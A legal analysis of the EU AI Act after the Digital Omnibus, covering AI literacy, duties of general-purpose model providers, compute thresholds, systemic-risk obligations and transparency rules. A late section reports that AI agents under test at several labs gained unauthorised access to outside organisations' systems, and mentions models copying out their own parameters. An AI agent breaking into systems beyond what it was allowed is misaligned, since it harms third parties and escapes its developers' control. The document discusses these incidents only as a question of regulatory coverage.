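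The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment, saying that its amendments were technical and that there were no policy options that could meaningfully be compared. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected that reasoning for the digital package as a whole. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the package's estimates of cost savings simplistic and one-sided. The Commission was wrong about the options for literacy, at least, because Parliament and the Council later adopted one that it had not proposed.

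The best argument against the change is that it removed a standard an authority could check. An inspector could once have asked whether the people who rank job applicants understood the software well enough, but can now ask only what the employer did to help them understand it. Nobody had said what "sufficient" meant, which is a fair complaint about the old standard, but it is at least as much a reason to define the word, perhaps with examples for different jobs, as to delete it. The new text is easier to comply with but not much clearer, because it leaves unclear how much support is enough.

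The Commission also argued that deployers of high-risk systems would still have a training duty. Article 26(2) requires them to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But Article 26 is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so until December 2027 neither it nor Article 4 sets a level of competence for someone who uses AI to sort job applicants.

### Official help

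Under the new Article 4, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply on its information platform for the AI Act. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Neither task has a deadline. The Board addresses its recommendations to the Commission and member states, so companies will probably find the examples more useful, although Article 4 does not treat copying one as proof of compliance.

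Organisations can consult a repository of more than 40 AI literacy initiatives from companies and the public sector, according to data.europa.eu. In guidance written for the old text, the European Commission told companies that no single approach works for everyone, and that they do not need external training or certification or have to appoint an AI officer. All of this should hold for the new duty, which is less demanding.

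### A firm of 40 people

A hypothetical firm of 40 people gives all its staff a chatbot and uses a purchased tool to rank job applicants, so it is a deployer of both systems. Three employees handle recruitment, with help from a freelance recruiter.

The firm should start by listing its AI systems, who uses each one and whom the results affect. Everyone who uses the chatbot then needs basic training, which might take an hour. They should know that it can confidently make things up, which confidential or personal data they must not enter, when to check an answer before relying on it, and whom to ask if something goes wrong. An accountant and a copywriter will run into different problems, so examples from their own work are better than a general lecture on AI.

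The three recruiters and the freelancer need more, because a mistake could lose an applicant a job. They should read the provider's instructions and learn what information the ranking is based on, how it might disadvantage some groups, and when to overrule it. It also helps to read some of the low-ranked applications in full. They should also be able to recognise features that Article 5 prohibits. For example, if the provider adds a function that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews, the recruiters must not switch it on.

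Article 4 does not require a written record, but without one the firm would struggle to show an authority that it had done anything. Two pages would probably be enough, covering:

- the AI systems in use, and who uses them
- what training or guidance each group received, and when, with a copy of the material
- a sentence or two on why the recruiters got more than everyone else
- updates, for example after a new employee joined or the provider changed the tool.

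The firm does not have to test its staff. A short quiz would show whether its training works, and a bad result would not in itself put the firm in breach. If a recruiter clearly does not understand the ranking tool, though, it would be sensible to keep that person off it until they do. The firm will need competent people in that role by December 2027 anyway.

### Who can punish a breach

Article 4 is not among the provisions listed in Article 99(4), which caps fines for a large company at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, Article 99(1), as amended, requires every member state to lay down penalties or other enforcement measures for "any infringement" of the Act, including breaches of Article 4. These must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can be warnings or other non-monetary measures as well as fines. A firm with offices in two countries could therefore get a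 warning in one and a fine in the other for the same lack of training.

The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains that national market surveillance authorities supervise the duty. The Omnibus did not change that for most employers, but the AI Office supervises some operators, mainly the largest online platforms and companies whose AI systems run on their own group's models. Under the new Article 75c(4)(a), the AI Office can fine these operators up to the maximum in Article 99(4) for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". On its ordinary meaning, this covers the literacy duty in Article 4.

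The firm of 40 is not affected, even if the AI Office supervises the company that makes its chatbot. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A single company can therefore have two supervisors. If a chatbot developer ranks its job applicants with a tool from an unrelated firm, the AI Office would check whether its staff understand the chatbot, and a national authority would check whether its recruiters understand the ranking tool.

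A developer could contest a fine by citing recital 8, where legislators justified a softer duty partly by saying that literacy should not depend on sanctions. But the same law lets the AI Office impose fines in the millions for neglecting AI literacy. Legislators may not have intended this, since recital 8 does not mention the new power, but the wording of Article 75c prevails. A weaker objection is that the AI Office enforces obligations "in relation to" particular AI systems, while Article 4 is about people. This argument looks weak because those people operate and use the systems. The AI Office can also take the milder step of accepting a company's promise to train its staff and making that promise legally binding.

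## Duties of all general-purpose AI model providers

The firm of 40 uses a chatbot that another company built, possibly on a model from a third company. Chapter V of the AI Act regulates that third company. The Omnibus amended Articles 50 and 56 but did not change Articles 51 to 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

The changes that affect model providers are elsewhere in the Act. Legislators rewrote one paragraph of Article 56, on codes of practice, and added Article 4a, which lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, if strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This permission has strict conditions and creates no new duty.

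### Models and systems

A general-purpose AI model is only a component, even though it can perform a wide range of tasks. According to recital 97, it becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

If one company trains a language model and sells access to it, and another uses it to build a legal research app, the first is the provider of a model and the second is the provider of a system. If the first company also offers its own chatbot, it has both sets of duties. The same goes for AI agents, which carry out actions as well as producing text. The Act doesn't mention agents, but the European Commission says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system.

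The duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this to include offering the model for download, through a cloud service or inside a phone app. It also includes purely internal use, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it in-house to decide claims is therefore covered. The guidelines do not explain when internal use is "essential", so it is less clear whether a developer is covered if it uses an unreleased model only to help write the software it sells.

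Another difficult case is a model that reaches the EU indirectly. An American developer might license its model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission treats the American developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider and must document a model it did not train.

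### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added an indicative test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication.

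A common way to estimate training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the model.

- A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^22 operations. This is just below the threshold.
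- A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same text, needs 7.2 × 10^23, or about seven times the threshold.

The smaller model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. Its provider can't be sure whether the model is already above the threshold, because the guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, and 9 × 10^22 plus 30% exceeds it.

The threshold comes from recital 98, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's draft had set it at 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after removing several models from its reference examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the eight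 remaining examples needed between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, so some of them still fall below the threshold.

The threshold is only an indication, and what the model can do takes precedence. A model that only transcribes speech, composes songs or sharpens images is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. But a model below the threshold is covered if it is exceptionally capable across many tasks.

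That second exception may become important because it lets a developer train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, without counting the larger model's compute. The small model can then be far more capable than its own training compute suggests. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may use benchmarks in future. It uses compute for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily and there is no agreed test of generality. This seems reasonable for small developers, who would otherwise need legal advice to find out whether the rules apply to them.

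### What every provider must do

Articles 53 and 54 contain five main duties:

| Duty | Who receives the result | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Exempt |
| Information for downstream developers | Companies that build the model into their systems | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Nobody in particular | Not exempt |
| Summary of training content | The public | Not exempt |
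| Authorised representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | The AI Office and national authorities, as a contact | Exempt |

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers have further duties under Article 55.

The **technical documentation** explains how the provider built and tested the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date for as long as the model is in use. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request it on their behalf.

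The **information for downstream developers** must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers must offer this information without being asked.

The Omnibus kept the date for the duty to inform downstream developers, but it postponed the high-risk rules, and helping developers meet those rules is one of the main purposes of the duty. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool might ask whether the model's training data included real job applications. The provider must describe the data in general terms, but Article 53 also protects the provider's trade secrets and does not specify where that protection ends. The company has less need of the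 answer for now because the high-risk rules do not yet apply to it.

The **copyright policy** must set out how the provider complies with EU copyright law. A 2019 EU directive generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. The policy must therefore include a way to identify and comply with these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. A provider whose crawler ignores all opt-outs clearly breaches this duty. If the crawler misses one publisher's opt-out among millions of web pages, the publisher may have a copyright claim, but it is harder to argue that the provider's policy is inadequate.

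The **summary of training content** must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a provider must publish the completed template as soon as it places a new model on the market. This is the only one of the five duties whose result the Act requires providers to publish, and so the only one outsiders can readily check. They can see whether a summary exists and follows the template, but not whether it is accurate.

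The **authorised representative** must verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, and must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Article 54 requires the provider to enable the representative to do its job.

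### Open-source models

A provider that releases a model openly does not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. Legislators reasoned that open models support research and are already transparent. But publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

To qualify, the provider must publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission excludes several common kinds of "open" licence:

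- those limited to research or non-commercial use
- those that require a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users
- those that forbid redistribution.

The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A model available only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertisements does not qualify, even if visitors pay nothing. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally counts as payment too. The provider may sell optional technical support, as long as the model works without it.

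The guidelines are less clear on safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission says that a licence may restrict use only to ensure attribution and distribution on comparable terms, but four paragraphs later it also allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The later paragraph addresses such restrictions directly, so a licence could probably forbid using a model to develop weapons. It probably couldn't forbid anything the provider considers "harmful", because restrictions must rest on objective criteria.

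### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

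The original training of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the limit is 2.4 × 10^23. By the same formula, a company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that limit. A law firm that fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of court judgments uses about 9.6 × 10^19 operations, or 1/2,500 of the limit.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train and can't estimate it, it must instead use a third of the general threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, the company would reach that threshold at roughly 700 billion tokens, about a seventh of the other limit. For models with systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

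A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative. Companies that fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service may not become providers, because the Commission gives weight to who controls the model's parameters.

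The test's obvious weakness is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests may take only a tiny fraction of the original compute, and it is unclear whether doing so makes someone a provider. The guidelines call the one-third rule indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's FAQ says more categorically that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. The guidelines are more detailed, and their underlying test is whether the change is significant, so a company that deliberately alters a model's risks would be unwise to rely on the FAQ.

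The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes the test as forward-looking. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous modifications, but it would also impose paperwork on thousands of companies like the law firm.

### Older models and new versions

Under Article 111(3), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Even then, the Commission does not expect them to retrain these models or make them unlearn data where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If records of the training data no longer exist, the provider must disclose and justify this in its copyright policy and training summary.

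Providers often update their models, so the value of the extra time depends on what counts as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training stage that gives it general abilities, and includes anything the original provider does to it afterwards, even after release. As Orrick points out, the one-third rule applies only to changes made by other companies.

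The cases below assume a model released in June 2025, except where a provider trains a new one, and no systemic risk.

| What happens in March 2026 | Who has duties | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original provider | 2 August 2027 |
| The provider fine-tunes the model and gives it a new name | Original provider | 2 August 2027 |
| The provider releases a model from a new pre-training run | That provider, for the new model | On release |
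| Another company modifies the old model with 1% of the original compute | Original provider | 2 August 2027 |
| Another company modifies the old model with 40% of the original compute | The second company, for its changes | On release |

Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules should apply to a third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025, and expects practical difficulties. The third party would have to document its changes immediately, while the company that trained the original model could wait until August 2027 to document the rest.

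Treating updates as the same model makes practical sense, because a provider that releases a small improvement every few weeks would otherwise have to start its paperwork again each time. For models already covered by the rules, it must keep its documentation current anyway. But until August 2027, the approach favours providers with older models. A provider could use more compute to improve a model from early 2025 than it used to pre-train it and still claim the later deadline, while a competitor that did the same work on that model would have to comply at once.

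Distillation is also hard to classify. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. A provider could argue that a small model distilled from an old one shares the old one's deadline, but if it trained the small model from scratch on a vast amount of text, that looks very much like a new pre-training run.

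### The code of practice

Article 53 lists what providers must produce but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some of that detail as specific measures in three chapters. The transparency chapter covers the documentation for authorities and downstream developers, and the copyright chapter covers the copyright policy. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

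Signing the code is voluntary, but every provider must meet the duties it covers. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, for example by analysing how its own measures differ from those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters.

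The code still gives weaker protection than a harmonised standard, a technical standard that EU standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, while following the code is good evidence of compliance but does not create that presumption.

In the FAQ, the AI Office also promised to assume good faith until 2 August 2026 if signatories did not implement every commitment immediately. This promise had limited value because the Commission could not fine them before that date.

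### The change to Article 56(6)

The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board used to assess the code together. Under the Omnibus, the Commission now decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the Board has in practice gone from joint assessor to adviser.

Legislators also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. According to recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission can still write common rules for all model providers under Article 56(9), but now that the code is finished, it can do so only if the code proves inadequate. It therefore has no obvious way to apply an adequate code to companies that refuse to sign it.

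Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows that the amendment left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) unchanged. They still require extra proof from providers who do not follow an "approved" code. Taken literally, this could now include every signatory, because nobody can formally approve a code any more. Recital 41 suggests a more sensible reading, that providers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but this is evidently a mistake for Article 55(2).

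### Who signed

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that by the end of July 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed.

Neither company broke the law by declining. X must show by other means that its documentation and copyright policy are adequate, and Meta must do the same for every duty the code covers. They have until August 2027 to do so for models they released before August 2025.

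## Extra duties for models with systemic risk, and when they begin

For an ordinary model, Chapter V mainly requires the provider to write documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. Article 55 adds four duties for the most capable models because they may pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to such models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

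These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change them. But lawyers disagree about when in a model's life the duties begin.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

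The formula from the previous section gives a first estimate for two models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, training takes 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63% of the threshold.
- With 405 billion parameters, it takes 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the threshold.

The 30% error that the Commission tolerates would not move either model across the line.

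The formula can understate the total because it covers only the training of the model itself. For this threshold, the European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate training data. If the provider of the smaller model uses the larger one to generate 5 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best tenth as part of its training data and publishes none of it, all 5 trillion tokens count, because the provider had to generate them to find the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or about 4 × 10^24 operations. That brings the total to just over 10^25, which puts the smaller model in the class too.

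A provider can leave the compute spent generating text out of its compute total if that text is publicly accessible. It can also leave out compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and training a parent model used for distillation.

A company can instead calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it reaches. With the values the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, of which the chip achieves half), 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

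### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Providers usually know in advance because they reserve computing capacity long before they train a large model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run starts.

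The provider of the 405-billion-parameter model must notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, perhaps months before the model exists. In the notice, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the method. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model, if it used no generated data, does not have to notify anyone yet, but it must keep counting compute because training on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring the model to the threshold.

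All of this relies on the company's own figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asking the EU to build the capacity to check such figures, including those on compute. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, but it has to find out about the model first.

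### Arguing that a model is not risky

A provider can argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, despite meeting the threshold. Its best chance is to show that the model falls well short of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

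The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" becomes more demanding as the technology improves, but the threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have been among the most advanced in 2024. By late 2026 its provider would probably have a decent argument that it doesn't belong in the class, especially as the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A new model can therefore stay out of the class because competitors' models have improved, even if it is as capable as one that belonged there two years earlier.

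### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate models that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The first three criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the training compute. Others include test results, the number of users and access to tools. The European Commission adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

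The Commission could use this power for a small but very capable distilled model, or for the 70-billion-parameter model if millions of people used it as an autonomous agent.

The provider of a designated model has the extra duties from the moment the Commission informs it of the designation. A provider that failed to give the required notification has had them since its model met the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission has been able to make designation and reassessment decisions since August 2025, and it must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

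The one-third rule for modified models also applies here. A company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the amount needed to train the 70-billion-parameter model from scratch.

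### The four duties in Article 55

Providers must **evaluate** the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, for example by tricking it into explaining how to build a weapon. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that providers must do this in particular before the first release, and that they can use their own staff or outside testers. The field cannot yet fully meet the requirement for standardised protocols. The Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first and plans to allow for that, so a provider whose two sets of testers disagree has not necessarily broken the law.

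Providers must **assess and reduce systemic risks** at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development. The Commission expects this to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. For example, suppose a provider puts a model on sale and a year later gives it access to users' email and web browsers. Last year's assessment is now out of date because the model can act on a mistake or a malicious instruction, though the model itself hasn't changed.

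They must **report serious incidents** to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the Commission applies the same four kinds of harm to models:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights
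- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", such as someone stealing the model's parameters or the model copying them out by itself. It is less clear whether a provider must report an agent that breaks into another company's server and looks around but damages nothing. None of the four harms fits this case well, and the added category could cover only attacks on the model or also attacks by it. The wider reading seems better because the Commission justifies the addition partly by the duty to assess risks, but a provider could dispute that reading.

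Finally, they must ensure adequate **cybersecurity** for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. If the provider publishes the parameters itself, protecting them from theft matters mainly before release. Open-source providers must meet all four duties.

### The code's safety and security chapter

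Article 55 is about a page long. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, sets out a routine for meeting the article's requirements, based on two documents and a set of deadlines.

The first document, the **framework**, covers the whole company. It describes how the provider identifies and analyses systemic risks, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also choose points during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which they will run lighter evaluations.

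The **model report** covers a single model. In it, the provider describes the evaluations and safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states what would change that conclusion. The provider should submit the report to the AI Office by the time of release, but can take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

Suppose the provider of the 405-billion-parameter model settles its training plan on 1 March 2027 and notifies the Commission on 15 March. Under the code, it should have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying, by 12 April, and in any case at least two weeks before release. It then evaluates the model at the chosen points during training and finishes the model report for the release in, say, October, so most of this work comes before release.

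For incidents, the code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

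The provider then updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. These periods do not bind companies that have not signed. But a non-signatory that took a month to report a death would find it hard to argue that the delay was reasonable, because signatories have agreed to report deaths within ten days.

### The case against covering models in testing

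In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

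That depends on whether Article 55 applies to internal research at all. The doubt is older than the incidents, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) discussed it in April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. Their argument can be laid out in four premises:

1. **The research exclusion.** Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.
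2. **The definition.** Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A model that is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act cannot be one with systemic risk.
3. **The provider.** Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.
4. **The facts.** The company had not placed the tested model on the market.

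If all four hold, Article 55 did not apply to the model when the incident happened. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from the research exclusion and the definition that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* also lists research and development before release among the exemptions. The exclusion applies even though the company plans to sell the model, because recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) extends it to "product-oriented" testing.

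This policy is sensible because companies discover dangerous capabilities by testing for them, preferably before anyone else can use the model. A company might test less thoroughly if each bad result exposed it to a fine.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", as the wording on Mishcon de Reya's site shows. The Act defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An agent that leaves a simulation against its developer's wishes hardly fits that description, but a company that deliberately runs an unreleased agent on live websites has a much weaker claim to the exclusion. The exclusion applies only to the AI Act, so a company may still be liable under other laws, such as data protection or computer crime laws.

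### The case for covering them

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout that lifecycle, so the duty begins before release. This mainly contradicts the third premise, that a company has duties only once it has placed the model on the market.

Several parts of the Act support the Commission's reading, though none is conclusive. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes risks from "the development" of a model, but a company could reply that it can assess those risks at release, for example by checking whether someone tampered with the training data. Article 52 requires notice of a model that may not exist yet, which suggests that the Act applies to unfinished models in some way. But Article 52 requires only a notice, not risk management, and legislators could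 have intended it as a narrow exception.

Both sides can quote recital 97. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The next sentence excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The word "sole", which is not in Article 3(63), helps the Commission if a company's staff also use the unreleased model for ordinary work, such as writing the software the company sells.

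The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise excludes systemic-risk models from the exception for purely internal use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, but reads Article 2(8) as excluding research and development before any deployment. Its argument would support the Commission's position on models that a company already uses internally, but not on models that it is only testing.

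Signatories to the code promise to evaluate models during development, so they have accepted in practice that safety work starts before release. This is limited support for the view that the legal duties also start then, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. The promises matter more once the model is released. For example, a model report that left out a serious incident during testing would be strong evidence that the provider had not assessed the risks properly.

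The lifecycle reading also has the awkward result that nobody can know during a test whether the duties apply, because that may depend on whether the company later releases the model. If a company tests a model in July and releases it in October, the Commission can say that the duties applied in July. If the company instead abandons the model in August, it never becomes the model's provider, and the duties may never have covered the test.

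### New versions of models already on sale

Many tested models are new versions of a model already on the market, and the Commission treats them as the same model. The fourth premise is then false, because the company has already placed the model on the market. The arguments based on the research exclusion and the definition also fail, since both concern only the time before release.

The guidelines are not binding, so a company could argue that each version is a separate model, at least for the research exclusion. But a company that has relied on the same broad meaning of "model" to save paperwork or claim the August 2027 deadline can't easily reject it here.

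| Model under test | If the duties begin at release | If they begin with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| New model, released later | From release | From the start of pre-training |
| New model, never released | Never | Unclear, because it never has a provider |
| New version of a model first released after 2 August 2025 | Already, unless the version is a separate model | Already |
| New version of a model first released before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027, unless the version is a separate model | By 2 August 2027 |

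The last row could be inconvenient for the Commission. If it argues that a tested model is merely a version of an old one, it might bring the model under Article 55 but also give the provider until August 2027 to comply.

For a new model, the companies have the better argument until release, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing and neither recitals nor guidelines can override it. After release, the Commission can probably look back at the testing phase, because a provider that ignored a serious incident during testing has not properly assessed the model it is selling. For a new version of a model first released after 2 August 2025, the Commission has the better case from the start.

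### What would settle it

Resolving the question would take a Commission decision that a company breached Article 55 during testing. The company could ask the EU's General Court to annul that decision, and the losing side could appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Opening an investigation would not be enough, and new guidelines would only restate the Commission's opinion.

Even that might not produce a general answer. If the tested model were a version of one already on sale, the judges could uphold the decision without ruling on unreleased models. The case could also end earlier if the company offered safety commitments and the Commission made them binding.

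Parliament and Council could settle the matter faster by amending Article 2(8) to say whether it covers models with systemic risk. They amended the Act through the Omnibus in June 2026, but that was before OpenAI disclosed its incident in July.

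## Transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 and is the main set of duties that first applied that day. Its four duties all concern AI systems rather than the models inside them.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | People who interact directly with the system | Tell them they are dealing with AI | Obvious cases; law enforcement |
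| 50(2) | Provider | Anyone who may come across the output | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial alteration; law enforcement |
| 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Tell them the system is operating | Law enforcement |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The audience of a deepfake, or of AI-written text on a matter of public interest | Label it as artificial | Lighter label for art and satire; text with human review and editorial responsibility; law enforcement |

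People must receive this information clearly and no later than when they first encounter the system or its output. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the four duties. It gave older systems extra time to meet one of them and amended the paragraph on codes of practice.

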